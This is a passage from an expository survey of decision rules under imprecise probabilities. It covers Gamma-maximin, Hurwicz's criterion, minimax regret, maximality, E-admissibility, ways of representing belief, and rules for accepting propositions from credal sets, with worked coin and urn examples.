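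The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of models such that f is at least as good as g exactly when

min Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ min Eₚ[u(g)], with both minima over C.

The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options. As in Bewley's theorem, it is derived from the preferences. The proof first sets each option's value equal to the sure payment that the agent finds equally good. Certainty-independence implies that adding a constant to an option's payoffs adds the same constant to its value, and that doubling the payoffs doubles the value. Uncertainty aversion then implies that the value of a sum of two options is at least the sum of their values. By a theorem of geometry, every option therefore has a probability function that makes its expected utility equal to its value, and makes no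 other option's expected utility lower than that option's value. These functions, together with their averages and limits, make up C.

### Completing the provable preferences

Gilboa and colleagues reach the same rule by a different route. They start with an agent who has the provable preferences of the previous section, written f ≿ g, and ask how she should choose when she can prove nothing. Let f ⊵ g mean that she counts f as at least as good as g when she has to choose. Two conditions connect the relations:

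- **Consistency:** if f ≿ g, then f ⊵ g.
- **Caution:** if f is constant and g is not provably at least as good as f, then f ⊵ g.

Consistency is hard to reject because it only stops the agent from choosing against her own proofs. Caution is much more demanding, because it requires her to choose a sure thing over an uncertain option whenever she hasn't proved which is better.

Together, these conditions fix the value of every option. A is provably at least as good as a sure payment of 0.4 or less, so by Consistency the agent counts it as at least as good. A is not provably at least as good as any sure payment above 0.4, because the chance of heads might be 0.4, so by Caution she counts any such payment as at least as good as A. By continuity, A must be worth exactly 0.4 to her, which is its lower expectation. By the same reasoning, C is worth 0.3, so by transitivity she chooses A over C.

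The joint theorem assumes that ≿ meets the conditions of the unanimity theorem and that ⊵ meets Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions other than uncertainty aversion. Consistency and Caution then hold if and only if the same set C and utility function u represent both relations, ≿ by the unanimity rule and ⊵ by Gamma-maximin. Uncertainty aversion follows from the other conditions. A second theorem strengthens Caution so that the agent strictly prefers the sure thing whenever the alternative is not provably at least as good. This theorem assumes only that ⊵ is complete, transitive and continuous.

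Gamma-maximin always gives the agent a choice, but she may not be able to defend it. Suppose she takes A over C, and a critic objects that the chance of heads may be 0.4, which would give C an expected utility of 0.6 and A only 0.4. Neither can prove the other wrong, because the chance may also be 0.7, which would give A an expected utility of 0.7 and C only 0.3. She can say that she will take A, but not that A is at least as good as C. Her choice of B from all three options is no easier to defend.

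An observer can't tell from a single choice whether the agent can prove it is better, but can tell from her complete ranking. Gilboa and colleagues cite earlier work by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who identify the preferences that stay the same when both options are mixed with any third option in any proportion. For an agent who follows Gamma-maximin, these are exactly the preferences that hold on every model in her set. Her preference for A over C is not one of them, because mixing both options with A reverses it.

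### Extreme caution and far-fetched models

Hill describes a common complaint that the rule's caution seems extreme. An urn contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion, so the agent's models give black every probability from 0 to 1, and a bet on black has a lower expectation of 0. An agent using Gamma-maximin therefore prefers a bet on black from an urn with one black ball and ninety-nine white ones, which is worth 0.01.

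Hill replies that the credal set need not contain every probability distribution the evidence leaves open. Bayesians' beliefs go beyond their evidence, and other agents' beliefs may too. If the agent's models put the probability of black between 0.4 and 0.6, the bet on the unknown urn has a lowest expected utility of 0.4, and she easily prefers it.

This reply has a drawback. She may have the narrower set because she believes more than the evidence supports, or because she minds uncertainty less. Economists call one agent more uncertainty averse than another if, whenever the first likes an uncertain option at least as much as some sure payment, so does the second. Hill cites a theorem by Ghirardato and Marinacci that, for agents with the same utilities who follow Gamma-maximin, this holds exactly when the second agent's set is contained in the first's. So a credal set inferred from an agent's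 choices reflects both her beliefs and her attitude to uncertainty. That is awkward for public decisions such as climate policy, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and society the values. Gilboa and colleagues' approach does better here if C comes from what the agent can prove, but then the complaint about extreme caution applies again. They accept that Caution is extreme, and mention milder ways of completing the provable preferences, such as applying Gamma-maximin to a smaller set within C. If the completed preferences also satisfy full independence, the smaller set contains only one model.

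*Knightian uncertainty* gives a more striking example, in which a tennis match is already over and one of the agent's two models gives Anabel's victory a probability of 0, while the other gives it a probability of 1. Under Gamma-maximin, the agent refuses a billion-to-one bet on either player, because she would lose her stake under one of the models. She accepts if she can hedge by betting on both players or tossing a fair coin to pick one, since her expected gain is then enormous under both models. But she still refuses if she can bet on only one player and someone else has named the player.

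The rule is also very sensitive to unlikely models. Suppose the agent with the coin admits one more model, on which the coin never lands heads. A's value drops from 0.4 to 0, and she would give it up for a sure 0.01. Adding any number of models that put the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.7 would have changed nothing. Gardiner restricts Wald's rule to realistic worst cases, a restriction Sunstein endorses as important. Credal sets can be restricted in the same way, but the agent then has to decide which models are realistic before she applies the rule, and a slight difference between two models can determine which one she ignores entirely. Robust control makes this cutoff less abrupt by penalising models according to their distance from a baseline.

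### Ruling out its own choices

A different objection applies Gamma-maximin to the choice of how to choose. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use Ellsberg's urn, with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow. There are two problems, and in each the agent picks one of two bets:

| Problem | Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
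| 1 | On red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1 | On blue, with 1 added | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | On blue or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 2 | On red or yellow, with 1 added | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |

An agent who follows Gamma-maximin bets on red in the first problem and on blue or yellow in the second. These are Ellsberg's choices, and she makes them even though each means giving up the extra 1.

Now suppose she has to leave instructions for a broker, and thinks he is equally likely to face either problem. If she tells him to choose as she would, she expects 5 whichever colour comes up. For example, if the marble is red, she gets 10 in the first problem and 0 in the second. If she tells him to do the opposite, she expects 6 whichever colour comes up. Gamma-maximin therefore forbids her to tell the broker to follow Gamma-maximin. Pettigrew and colleagues call such a theory self-undermining and argue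 that it can't be correct, because if it were, it would be irrational to choose as the correct theory of rational choice requires.

People sometimes have good reasons to restrict their own future choices. Ulysses did so before he heard the Sirens because he expected temptation to change what he wanted. The agent with the broker, however, expects no change in her utilities or her beliefs about the urn, and following the rule takes her no time or effort.

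One reply is that Gamma-maximin applies to ordinary decisions, not to instructions to brokers. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its supporters present it as a theory of all decisions, and that for any choice between instructions there is an ordinary choice with the same probabilities and payoffs. Another reply is to let the agent's beliefs about the urn change when she learns which problem she faces, even though this is independent of the marble. Pettigrew and colleagues consider that very hard to accept.

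Few people face exactly these two problems with equal probability, so a defender could also object that the example is contrived. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022) tests a much broader case. The agent's models give the first of two states a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. She will choose among three options whose payoffs are whole numbers up to some maximum, and every such problem is equally likely. By its own standard, Gamma-maximin still does worse than maximising expected utility with the first state's probability set at 0.35. Pettigrew and colleagues also prove a general result. It assumes that the agent has exact probabilities for the problems she may face, and that on every model the probability of a tie for the best option is zero. Gamma-maximin then permits a plan only if, with probability 1, the plan maximises expected utility on a single model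 from her set.

The trouble arises because the rule violates full independence. Until the decision maker learns which problem she faces, her uncertainty works like a mixture, so the two bets hedge each other. A defender can use this to explain why the advice changes, but the decision maker would still pay the broker to avoid choosing as she does.

An agent who chooses by the lowest expected utility could avoid this drawback by making a plan in advance and sticking to it. Pettigrew (2025) says in *Choosing from a point of view* that this amounts to the view that an agent may choose among several precise probability functions. The planner would then plan like a Bayesian and give up Ellsberg's choices in the urn example. Critics of the Bayesian view would find this a large concession, because those choices were the main reason for adopting the rule.

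Wald's rule has a similar problem with pairs of choices. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, describes an agent who can take a sure 1 or a gamble that pays 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise. She then chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 3 if it doesn't rain. Wald's rule takes the sure 1 both times, for a total of 2, while the two gambles together would have paid 3 whether or not it rained. Pettigrew does not think such cases are decisive, because a rule that does badly in one situation may make up for it in others. He therefore asks how well each rule does by its own standard over all the problems an agent might face. Wald's rule sometimes passes this test, but that is weak support for it, since a theory that permitted every option would pass too.

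### Hurwicz's criterion and minimax regret

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his weighted average of the worst and best cases in 1951. Let α be the weight on an option's lowest expected utility and 1 − α the weight on its highest. In the coin example, A is then worth 0.7 − 0.3α, so the agent prefers A to B unless α is above 5/6, and prefers A to C whatever α is.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) applies the criterion to the three-colour urn and shows that a higher α means greater aversion to uncertainty. The bet on blue is worth (2/3)(1 − α), which is less than the 1/3 for red exactly when α is above 1/2. The other half of Ellsberg's pattern also requires α above 1/2. With α at 3/4, the criterion ranks all bets on this urn as Gamma-maximin would if the probability of blue ranged only from 1/6 to 1/2, so here giving some weight to the best outcome is equivalent to narrowing the set of probabilities.

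People tend to prefer the known urn when there are two possible colours but the unknown urn when there are ten, and Hurwicz's criterion can fit both preferences. If the agent knows nothing about the proportions in the unknown urn, the criterion values a bet on one colour at 1 − α. With ten colours, the same bet on an urn with equal numbers of each is worth 0.1, so she prefers the unknown urn if α is below 0.9. With two colours, she prefers the known urn if α is above 0.5, so any α between 0.5 and 0.9 fits both preferences. Gamma-maximin can't favour the unknown urn with ten colours if it treats the colours alike, because ten equal lower probabilities can't be higher than 0.1 each.

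Hurwicz was thinking of cases with no probabilities, where the rule depends on the best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains his proof that a few plausible conditions force an agent to ignore everything in between. Two of these conditions are that relabelling the states makes no difference, and that merging two states makes no difference if each option has the same outcome in both. The agent must therefore be indifferent between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), although the second is better in one state and never worse.

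Under minimax regret, which Leonard Savage suggested, the agent picks the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest. An option's regret on a model is how far it falls short of the best option on that model. In the coin example, A's largest regret is 0.2, when the chance of heads is 0.4 and C is worth 0.6. B's is 0.25 and C's is 0.4, both when the chance of heads is 0.7. The agent therefore picks A, whereas under Gamma-maximin it would pick B.

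The weakness of minimax regret is that options the agent rejects can affect her choice. Adding an option D that loses 1 on heads and gains 2 on tails raises A's largest regret to 0.4 and B's to 0.35, because D is worth 0.8 if the chance of heads is 0.4. D's largest regret is 0.8, so she doesn't choose it, but she now picks B instead of A. Gamma-maximin values each option separately, so adding D doesn't change how it ranks the others.

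*Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) studies this effect in a search problem. An agent who wants to minimise her largest regret can explore several options before she picks one or settles for an outside option. Auster and Che find that she often becomes more likely to opt out as the number of options grows, because she fears searching the wrong ones. Recommendations can reduce this fear and encourage her to search. If exploring is costly and every option might prove worthless, an agent who followed Wald's rule would never search.

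## What each representation and each rule can distinguish

For the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, Gamma-maximin picks B, the sure 0.45, and maximality permits all three options. E-admissibility, which Levi defends, permits only options that have the highest expected utility on at least one model. A meets this condition when the chance of heads is at least 0.5, and C meets it when the chance is at most 0.5. The better of A and C is always worth at least 0.5, so B never meets it, and E-admissibility rules out the option that Gamma-maximin picks.

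Maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative is better on every model. E-admissibility rejects it if on every model some alternative is better, even if the alternative differs from model to model. For example, A might beat B only when the chance of heads is above 0.45, and C might beat B only when it is below 0.55. E-admissibility then rejects B, because at least one of A and C beats it whatever the chance of heads. Maximality does not reject B, because neither A nor C beats it on every model.

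### The limits of pairwise comparison

Suppose B pays 0.55 instead of 0.45. Comparing the options two at a time gives the same result as before, because A and C are each still better than B on some models and worse on others. But B is now the best of the three whenever the chance of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55, so E-admissibility permits it. Levi uses a similar pair of cases against maximality, which permits all three options in both cases. He objects that maximality ignores the size of differences in expected utility and uses only their direction.

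Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues showed in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003) that this is a general limit on rules that compare two options at a time, which include Gamma-maximin and maximality but not E-admissibility. Call a bet favourable if the rule requires the agent to take it when the only alternative is no bet. Schervish and colleagues prove that under each of the three rules, no finite collection of favourable bets adds up to a sure loss, so the usual test of coherence doesn't help to choose between the rules.

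E-admissibility also has a drawback, since it can permit an agent to choose B when the only alternative is A, and when the only alternative is C, but not when both are available. Levi accepts this because, in his view, an agent who chooses B over A has not judged B to be better, so she breaks no commitment when she later rejects B.

He also lets the agent use a second criterion to pick among the E-admissible options, such as the highest lower expectation. When all three options are available, only A and C are E-admissible, and she chooses A because its lower expectation is 0.4 and C's is 0.3. When only A and B are available, both are E-admissible, and she chooses B because its lower expectation is 0.45. Adding C therefore changes her choice from B to A, although she doesn't choose C. Minimax regret has the same weakness.

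It is also debatable whether an agent should always avoid an option that is never the best. Suppose the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and B pays 0.49. E-admissibility forbids B and permits A and C, either of which could be worth nothing. Levi compares choosing B to believing a proposition that one has already ruled out. But B is a hedge, and being unsure which model is right gives an agent a reason to hedge that she would not otherwise have.

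Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. It permits an option if, for each alternative, the option is at least as good on some model, provided that these models are close together. The original B, at 0.45, is at least as good as A only if the chance of heads is at most 0.45, and at least as good as C only if that chance is at least 0.55. The rule therefore permits B if the agent tolerates a gap of 0.1 between the models. With no tolerance the rule is E-admissibility, and with enough tolerance it is maximality. Jansen and colleagues also measure the size of the range of models on which an option is optimal. A is best over a range of 0.2 in the chance of heads and C over a range of only 0.1, a difference that E-admissibility alone does not capture.

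### When the agent can randomise

Suppose B is worth 0.45 again, and the agent can flip a fair coin to choose between A and C. This mixture is worth 0.5 on every model, so maximality rejects B too.

In general, if the agent can choose any mixture of her options, and her credal set is closed and convex, maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options. Schervish and colleagues credit this result to the statistician Peter Walley. One way to see why is to imagine a game in which the agent picks a mixture, an opponent picks a model, and the agent wins the amount by which her mixture's expected utility exceeds B's. If B is not the best option on any model, the agent has a winning reply to each model. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that some single mixture wins against every model.

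Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example with six options and a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. Gamma-maximin picks a sure 2.35, which maximality also permits. Another option pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing randomly between these two bets, with probability 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes suggests that the sure 2.35 should perhaps not count as optimal.

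This argument is convincing only if the agent can randomise. Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that she can, but Levi replies that agents usually cannot. He points out that if every mixture of options were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, instead adopt an axiom that covers agents who cannot randomise. If an option is unacceptable when its mixtures with the others are available, it is also unacceptable when they are not. E-admissibility satisfies both this axiom and independence, while maximality violates the axiom and Gamma-maximin violates independence. The axiom needs more defence than independence does, because an agent without a random device has to reject an option on the basis of mixtures she cannot choose.

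### Five ways of recording belief

A full list of the agent's pairwise preferences can thus omit something that bears on her choice. Campbell-Moore and Konek rank five ways of recording what an agent believes, from least to most general: lower and upper probabilities, lower and upper expectations, sets of desirable gambles, choice functions, and sets of sets of probabilities. Each can record some opinion that the one before it cannot.

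Lower and upper probabilities can lose comparisons between propositions. Suppose a fan thinks that her team is at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. She also thinks that it is at least as likely not to win as to win. If w, d and l are the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, her credal set contains every model with

w ≥ d ≥ l and d + l ≥ w.

A win has a probability of at most 1/2, because the other two results together are at least as likely. It has a probability of at least 1/3, because it is the most likely of the three. A draw has at least half of the remaining probability, so its probability is at least 1/4. The last column of the table gives another probability function, q.

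| Result | Lower probability | Upper probability | Probability on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Draw | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Loss | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Draw or loss | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

All of q's values are within the bounds, but q makes a draw more likely than a win. So someone who knew only the fan's lower and upper probabilities could not tell that she thinks a win is at least as likely as a draw.

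Lower expectations preserve this judgement. A bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has an expected utility of w − d. The lowest expected utility under the fan's models is 0, but under q it is −1/6. Each coherent list of lower expectations for all bets corresponds to exactly one closed, convex credal set, so the two representations are equivalent.

Lower expectations cannot always distinguish "at least as good" from "better". If we remove from the original coin's credal set the one model on which the chance of heads is exactly 0.4, A is better than a sure 0.4 on every remaining model. Its lower expectation is still 0.4, because the remaining models come arbitrarily close to that value. Campbell-Moore and Konek give the example of a dart that is equally likely to hit any point on a board. An agent may think the dart is likelier to hit a certain line than a certain point, but not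 by any positive amount. Her lower expectation for the difference is then 0, as it would be if she thought only that the line was at least as likely as the point.

A set of desirable gambles records these strict judgements. It lists every gamble that the agent strictly prefers to nothing, much like the list of preferred gambles in Bewley's proof. The list is coherent if it meets four conditions:

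- It leaves out the gamble that always pays 0.
- It includes every gamble that can gain and cannot lose.
- It includes every positive multiple of a gamble on the list.
- It includes the sum of any two gambles on the list.

With the 0.4 model removed, "A minus 0.4" is on the agent's list. *A polarity theory for sets of desirable gambles* (2017) explains what such lists add to ordinary credal sets by showing that they correspond to sets of lexicographic probabilities. A lexicographic probability is a sequence of probability functions, and the agent uses each function after the first only to break ties left by all the earlier ones. In the dart example, the first function can give both the line and the point a probability of 0, and a later one can give the line a higher probability than the point.

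### The coin with two identical faces

Sets of desirable gambles also do not record another kind of knowledge. Suppose an agent knows that a coin has two identical faces but has no idea whether they are heads or tails. She has two models, one in which the chance of heads is 1 and one in which it is 0. A gamble on one toss that pays a on heads and b on tails is worth a on the first model and b on the second, so she prefers it to nothing only if a and b are both positive.

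A second agent knows nothing about the coin's bias and has a model for every chance h from 0 to 1. The same gamble is worth ha + (1 − h)b, which is positive for every h exactly when a and b are both positive. The two agents therefore find the same gambles desirable, although the first knows something important that the second does not.

Two further gambles show the difference. One gains 1 on heads and loses 10 on tails, and the other loses 10 on heads and gains 1 on tails. Neither agent's list includes either gamble. But the first agent knows that one of them is worth 1, because the coin is certain to land one particular way. The second agent cannot conclude this, since both gambles are worth −4.5 if the coin is fair.

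One can record the first agent's knowledge by listing every set of gambles that she believes contains at least one desirable gamble. Jasper De Bock and Gert de Cooman show in *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018) that this list determines which options she rejects from any menu. She rejects an option exactly when subtracting its payoffs from those of each alternative gives a set of gambles on her list. A choice function, which gives the permitted options for every menu, therefore contains the same information as the list.

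Pairwise preferences alone do not determine a choice function. According to *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017), maximality gives the most conservative choice function that fits them, the one that rejects the fewest options. E-admissibility rejects more options, including B in the original example. *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019) shows that every coherent choice function corresponds to a set of pairwise preference orders. Under further conditions, each order comes from a single probability function.

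The example with identical faces depends on allowing only bets about one toss. If the agents can also bet that two tosses will match, the first agent will accept that bet at any odds and the second will not, so even a list of desirable gambles distinguishes them. Describing the possible outcomes in more detail can therefore recover some of what a simple representation loses.

The philosopher Sarah Moss's framework is at the top of the ranking. In it, each of an agent's beliefs is a set of probability functions, such as the set of those on which rain is more likely than not, and the agent's whole state of belief is a set of such sets. Campbell-Moore and Konek imagine a dartboard with a thin bonus ring that is in play only at certain times. One agent believes that the probability of winning by hitting the ring is exactly 0. Another leaves open whether it is 0 or infinitesimal (positive but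 smaller than every ordinary positive number). Moss's framework can distinguish these agents, whereas choice functions of the kind described above cannot.

Some differences at this level do not affect betting. An agent who believes both that two coins are independent and that they are not contradicts herself, but nobody can use these beliefs to sell her bets that are sure to lose, because neither belief commits her to any substantial bet. Campbell-Moore and Konek prove that a finite collection of contradictory beliefs exposes an agent to a sure loss exactly when the beliefs still contradict each other after each belief's set of probabilities is made closed and convex.

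The ranking could continue beyond sets of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the worry that if one probability function is too precise, one set of them may be too precise as well. It answers that each further step makes the representation harder to use, so one should go only as far as the problem requires. This seems right, and for most decisions it makes the step to sets of sets hard to justify.

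### Which differences affect choice

A richer representation of belief does not change an agent's choices if its decision rule ignores the extra detail. Two pairs of credal sets for the coin illustrate this.

| Pair of credal sets | Gamma-maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chances from 0.4 to 0.7, with or without 0.4 itself | Same choices | Different choices | Different choices |
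| All chances from 0.4 to 0.7, or only 0.4 and 0.7 | Same choices | Same choices | Different choices |

In the first pair, maximality permits choosing a sure 0.4 over A only if the set contains the 0.4 model. Gamma-maximin values the two options equally either way, because it uses only lower expectations.

The second pair is a two-model set and its convex hull, which adds all the weighted averages of the set's members. As with the unanimity rule, adding the averages never changes a pairwise comparison, but it can change which of three options is best. If the agent can choose A, C or a sure 0.55, C is best on the 0.4 model and A is best on the 0.7 model. E-admissibility permits the sure 0.55 only if the set includes a chance between 0.45 and 0.55.

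Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that E-admissibility can distinguish any two different credal sets, convex or not. For each model, they construct a menu of bets and a sure payment. All the options are equally good on that model, but on any other model one of the bets is better than the sure payment. To test for a fair coin, for example, an observer can offer the bets A and C and a sure 0.5. All three are worth 0.5 if the coin is fair, but otherwise A or C is worth more. E-admissibility therefore permits the agent to take the sure 0.5 exactly when her credal set contains the fair coin. By offering such a menu for every possible model, the observer could in principle reconstruct the whole set.

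Schervish and colleagues show that even two convex sets can have the same pairwise comparisons but different E-admissible options. Their example has three states, and the sets differ by a single point on the boundary, where the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The options are:

- a sure 0.2
- a bet that pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise
- a gamble that pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states

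E-admissibility permits the gamble only if the set includes the extra point, where all three options are worth 0.2. On every other model in the set, one of the other two options is better than the gamble. Maximality permits the gamble with or without the extra point, even if the agent can randomise. The equivalence between the rules therefore needs a closed credal set, but it is hard to imagine a real decision that depends on a single boundary point.

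The missing averages matter more, and they do not always count in E-admissibility's favour. Suppose the agent with the identical-faced coin can bet on heads or on tails, gaining 1 if she is right and losing 10 if she is wrong, or refuse both bets. On each of her two models, one of the bets is worth 1, so refusing is never the best option and E-admissibility forbids it. She has to take a bet even though, for all she knows, it is certain to lose 10. Gamma-maximin requires her to refuse, and so would a Bayesian who thought heads and tails equally likely. Her knowledge that one of the bets is good is worth recording, but it is a poor reason to pick one blindly. Levi avoids this result by requiring credal sets to be convex. Adding the averages brings in the fair coin, on which refusing is best.

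### Averaging and independence

Requiring convexity has a price, because averaging can destroy an agreement that two propositions are independent. Suppose one model gives X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both treat them as independent. The probability of "X and Y" is then 1/9 on the first model and 4/9 on the second. On the equal average of the two models,

r(X and Y) = ½ × 1/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 5/18, but r(X) × r(Y) = ½ × ½ = 1/4.

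Since 5/18 is more than 1/4, Y is evidence for X under the average, although it is not under either of the original models. Cozman's *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* credits this example to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If the models are the opinions of committee members who agree that X and Y are independent, a convex credal set does not preserve that agreement.

As Cozman reports, Levi knew of this clash and replied that averaging does not affect lower and upper expectations. This is true, but averaging does affect which options are E-admissible under Levi's own rule. Levi also has a weaker notion of independence, which applies to the set of probabilities as a whole and not to each member. Under this notion, Y is irrelevant to X if learning Y leaves the set of probabilities for X unchanged. That condition holds here because the probability of X still ranges from 1/3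 to 2/3 over the whole convex set, even though learning Y raises it from 1/2 to 5/9 on the average model.

Seidenfeld and colleagues argue against convexity with a medical case. Two experts agree that a patient's allergy is independent of the weather. The first puts the probability of the allergy at 0.4 and of sunshine at 0.2, and the second puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Treatment 1 is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 otherwise, and treatment 2 is the reverse. The doctor can also choose by the weather, giving treatment 1 if it is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny, but this lowers the value by 0.01.

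| Option | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

E-admissibility forbids letting the weather decide if the doctor considers only the experts' two models, but permits it if the doctor also considers their average. Seidenfeld and colleagues see this as a reason to leave out the average, because the experts agree that the weather is medically irrelevant.

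Each expert considers the weather irrelevant to the allergy, but it may matter to a doctor who doesn't know which expert is right. Sunshine is four times as likely on the second expert's model as on the first's, so a sunny day also supports the second expert's opinion about the allergy. If one expert is right about both matters, giving up 0.01 to use this evidence is reasonable, and Gamma-maximin recommends it even without the average. If an expert who is right about the weather is no more likely to be right about the allergy, the doctor was wrong to leave out the models that combine one expert's view of the allergy with the other's view of the weather.

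## Asserting a proposition only when every model supports it

An agent also uses her credal set to decide what to believe or say outright. If a friend asks whether it will rain tomorrow, she can say yes, say no or decline to answer. For an agent with one model, the best-known rule is what the philosopher Richard Foley called the Lockean thesis, on which it is rational to believe a proposition if and only if its probability reaches some threshold. The threshold must be above 1/2, or she could believe both a proposition and its negation. With a threshold of 0.9, she believes that it will rain if the probability of rain is at least 0.9, believes that it won't if the probability is at most 0.1, and suspends judgement in between.

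Now suppose she has three models, which give rain probabilities of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.85. Kalpak (2022) points out in *Decision rules for imprecise Lockeans* that the thesis then forbids every attitude she could have. It permits her to believe that it will rain only if the whole interval of probabilities is above 0.9, to believe that it won't only if the whole interval is below 0.1, and to suspend judgement only if the whole interval is between 0.1 and 0.9. Her interval, from 0.85 to 0.95, meets none of these conditions.

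The conservative solution is to accept a proposition if and only if its lower probability reaches the threshold, and to suspend judgement if neither the proposition nor its negation passes. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, interprets the threshold this way when probabilities are intervals. Under this rule, a single model can prevent an assertion that all the others support. The lower probability of rain is 0.85 and that of no rain is 0.05, so the agent suspends judgement. If she drops the third model, the lower probability of rain rises to 0.92 and she can say that it will rain.

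Kyburg ties the threshold to the decisions the agent faces. Suppose she never has to risk more than three times what she could gain. Risking 3 to gain 1 breaks even at a probability of 0.75, so if a proposition is at least that probable, she can treat it as true in all these decisions. A threshold of 0.9 would suit an agent who might have to risk nine times her possible gain.

### The cost of extra models

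Adding a model to the credal set can lower a proposition's lower probability but never raise it, so an agent cannot come to accept a new proposition by adding models. A fourth model that gave rain a probability of 0.99 would not help her accept that it will rain. If her set contained every possible probability function, she would accept only propositions that are true in every state. Adding weighted averages of her models makes no difference, because an average of numbers that are all at least 0.9 is also at least 0.9.

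The rule can also allow the agent to assert a disjunction but neither of its parts. Suppose a lost hiker took either the north path or the south path. One of the agent's models gives the north path a probability of 1, and the other gives the south path a probability of 1. She can say that he went north or south, since this has a probability of 1 on both models. But each path has a probability of 0 on one of the models, so she can't say which he took, although she could have if she had used either model alone. An agent with a single model that gave each path a probability of 0.5 could make the same assertions about the paths.

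*Vagueness and imprecise credence* proposes an alternative to credal sets that has a similar feature. It treats the word "credence" as vague and applies supervaluationism, on which a sentence is true if it is true on every way of making its vague terms precise. Suppose the two models are the two ways of making the agent's credence precise. Then "she is certain of north or certain of south" is true, but neither "she is certain of north" nor "she is certain of south" is true.

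The veto is useful when evidence conflicts. Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, describes three people who report their blood types. Adam and Arnie say they are type A, and Ollie says he is type O. A perfectly reliable test then shows that Arnie and Ollie have the same type, and a further test shows that Adam shares it. Schultheis thinks someone who had believed Adam should now stop believing him. A single model that treats Arnie and Ollie as equally reliable gives no reason to stop, because their reports cancel out and the probability that Adam is type A stays the same.

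A credal set can explain it if one of the models trusts Ollie more. Suppose this model gives Adam's and Arnie's reports a probability of 0.9 each and Ollie's a probability of 0.95, and that A and O are the only possible types. Once Arnie and Ollie turn out to match, the probability that they are both type A is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

Learning that Adam matches them then lowers the probability that he is type A from 0.9 to about 0.81, which is enough to block the assertion.

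Schultheis still rejects the rule, because this explanation fails if every model trusts Arnie slightly more than Ollie. If the figures are 0.91 for Arnie and 0.9 for Ollie and Adam, the probability that Adam is type A rises to about 0.91, so the agent continues to believe it. Schultheis thinks the agent should still stop believing it. That intuition is less compelling, because two of the three reports favour type A and the agent is now slightly more confident than when she had only Adam's word.

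### Lotteries and conjunctions

Suppose a fair lottery has ten tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing, so with a threshold of 0.9 the agent accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. She also accepts that one will win, and these eleven propositions cannot all be true. This is Kyburg's lottery paradox, and a large enough lottery produces it for any threshold below 1. Requiring every model to agree does not prevent the contradiction, because the agent knows the lottery is fair, so her models all give the same probabilities.

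An agent can accept each of two consistent propositions without accepting their conjunction. Kyburg's *The Logic of Risky Knowledge* gives the example of drawing twice, with replacement, from an urn of a hundred balls, one of them black. The probability that a given draw is not black is 0.99, but the probability that neither is black is 0.9801. An agent who accepts propositions with a probability of at least 0.99 therefore accepts each claim but not their conjunction.

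If the threshold for accepting a proposition is 1 − ε, each accepted proposition has a probability of at most ε of being false on every model. The probability that at least one of k accepted propositions is false is then at most kε, so their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε on every model, whether or not the propositions are independent. With a threshold of 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8 for two propositions and 0 for ten. The agent can still draw conclusions from any single accepted proposition, because whatever that proposition entails is at least as probable.

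Kyburg thinks we should tolerate such inconsistency. A scientist can be confident that each of a thousand measurements is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally confident that at least one is not, without having grounds to reject any particular one. Forcing the accepted propositions to be consistent can have worse results. If the agent considers the lottery tickets in order and accepts that each will lose unless this contradicts what she has already accepted, she concludes that the tenth ticket will win, although its chance of winning is 0.1. If she considers them in reverse order, she concludes that the first will win.

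*Knowledge from Probability* (2021) suggests that knowledge is closed under conjunction only relative to a question. Someone can combine everything she knows about how one coin will land, but there may be no single question that covers what she knows about a hundred separate coins. This explains why small everyday inferences seem safe, but it doesn't allow her to assert everything she knows about all the coins at once.

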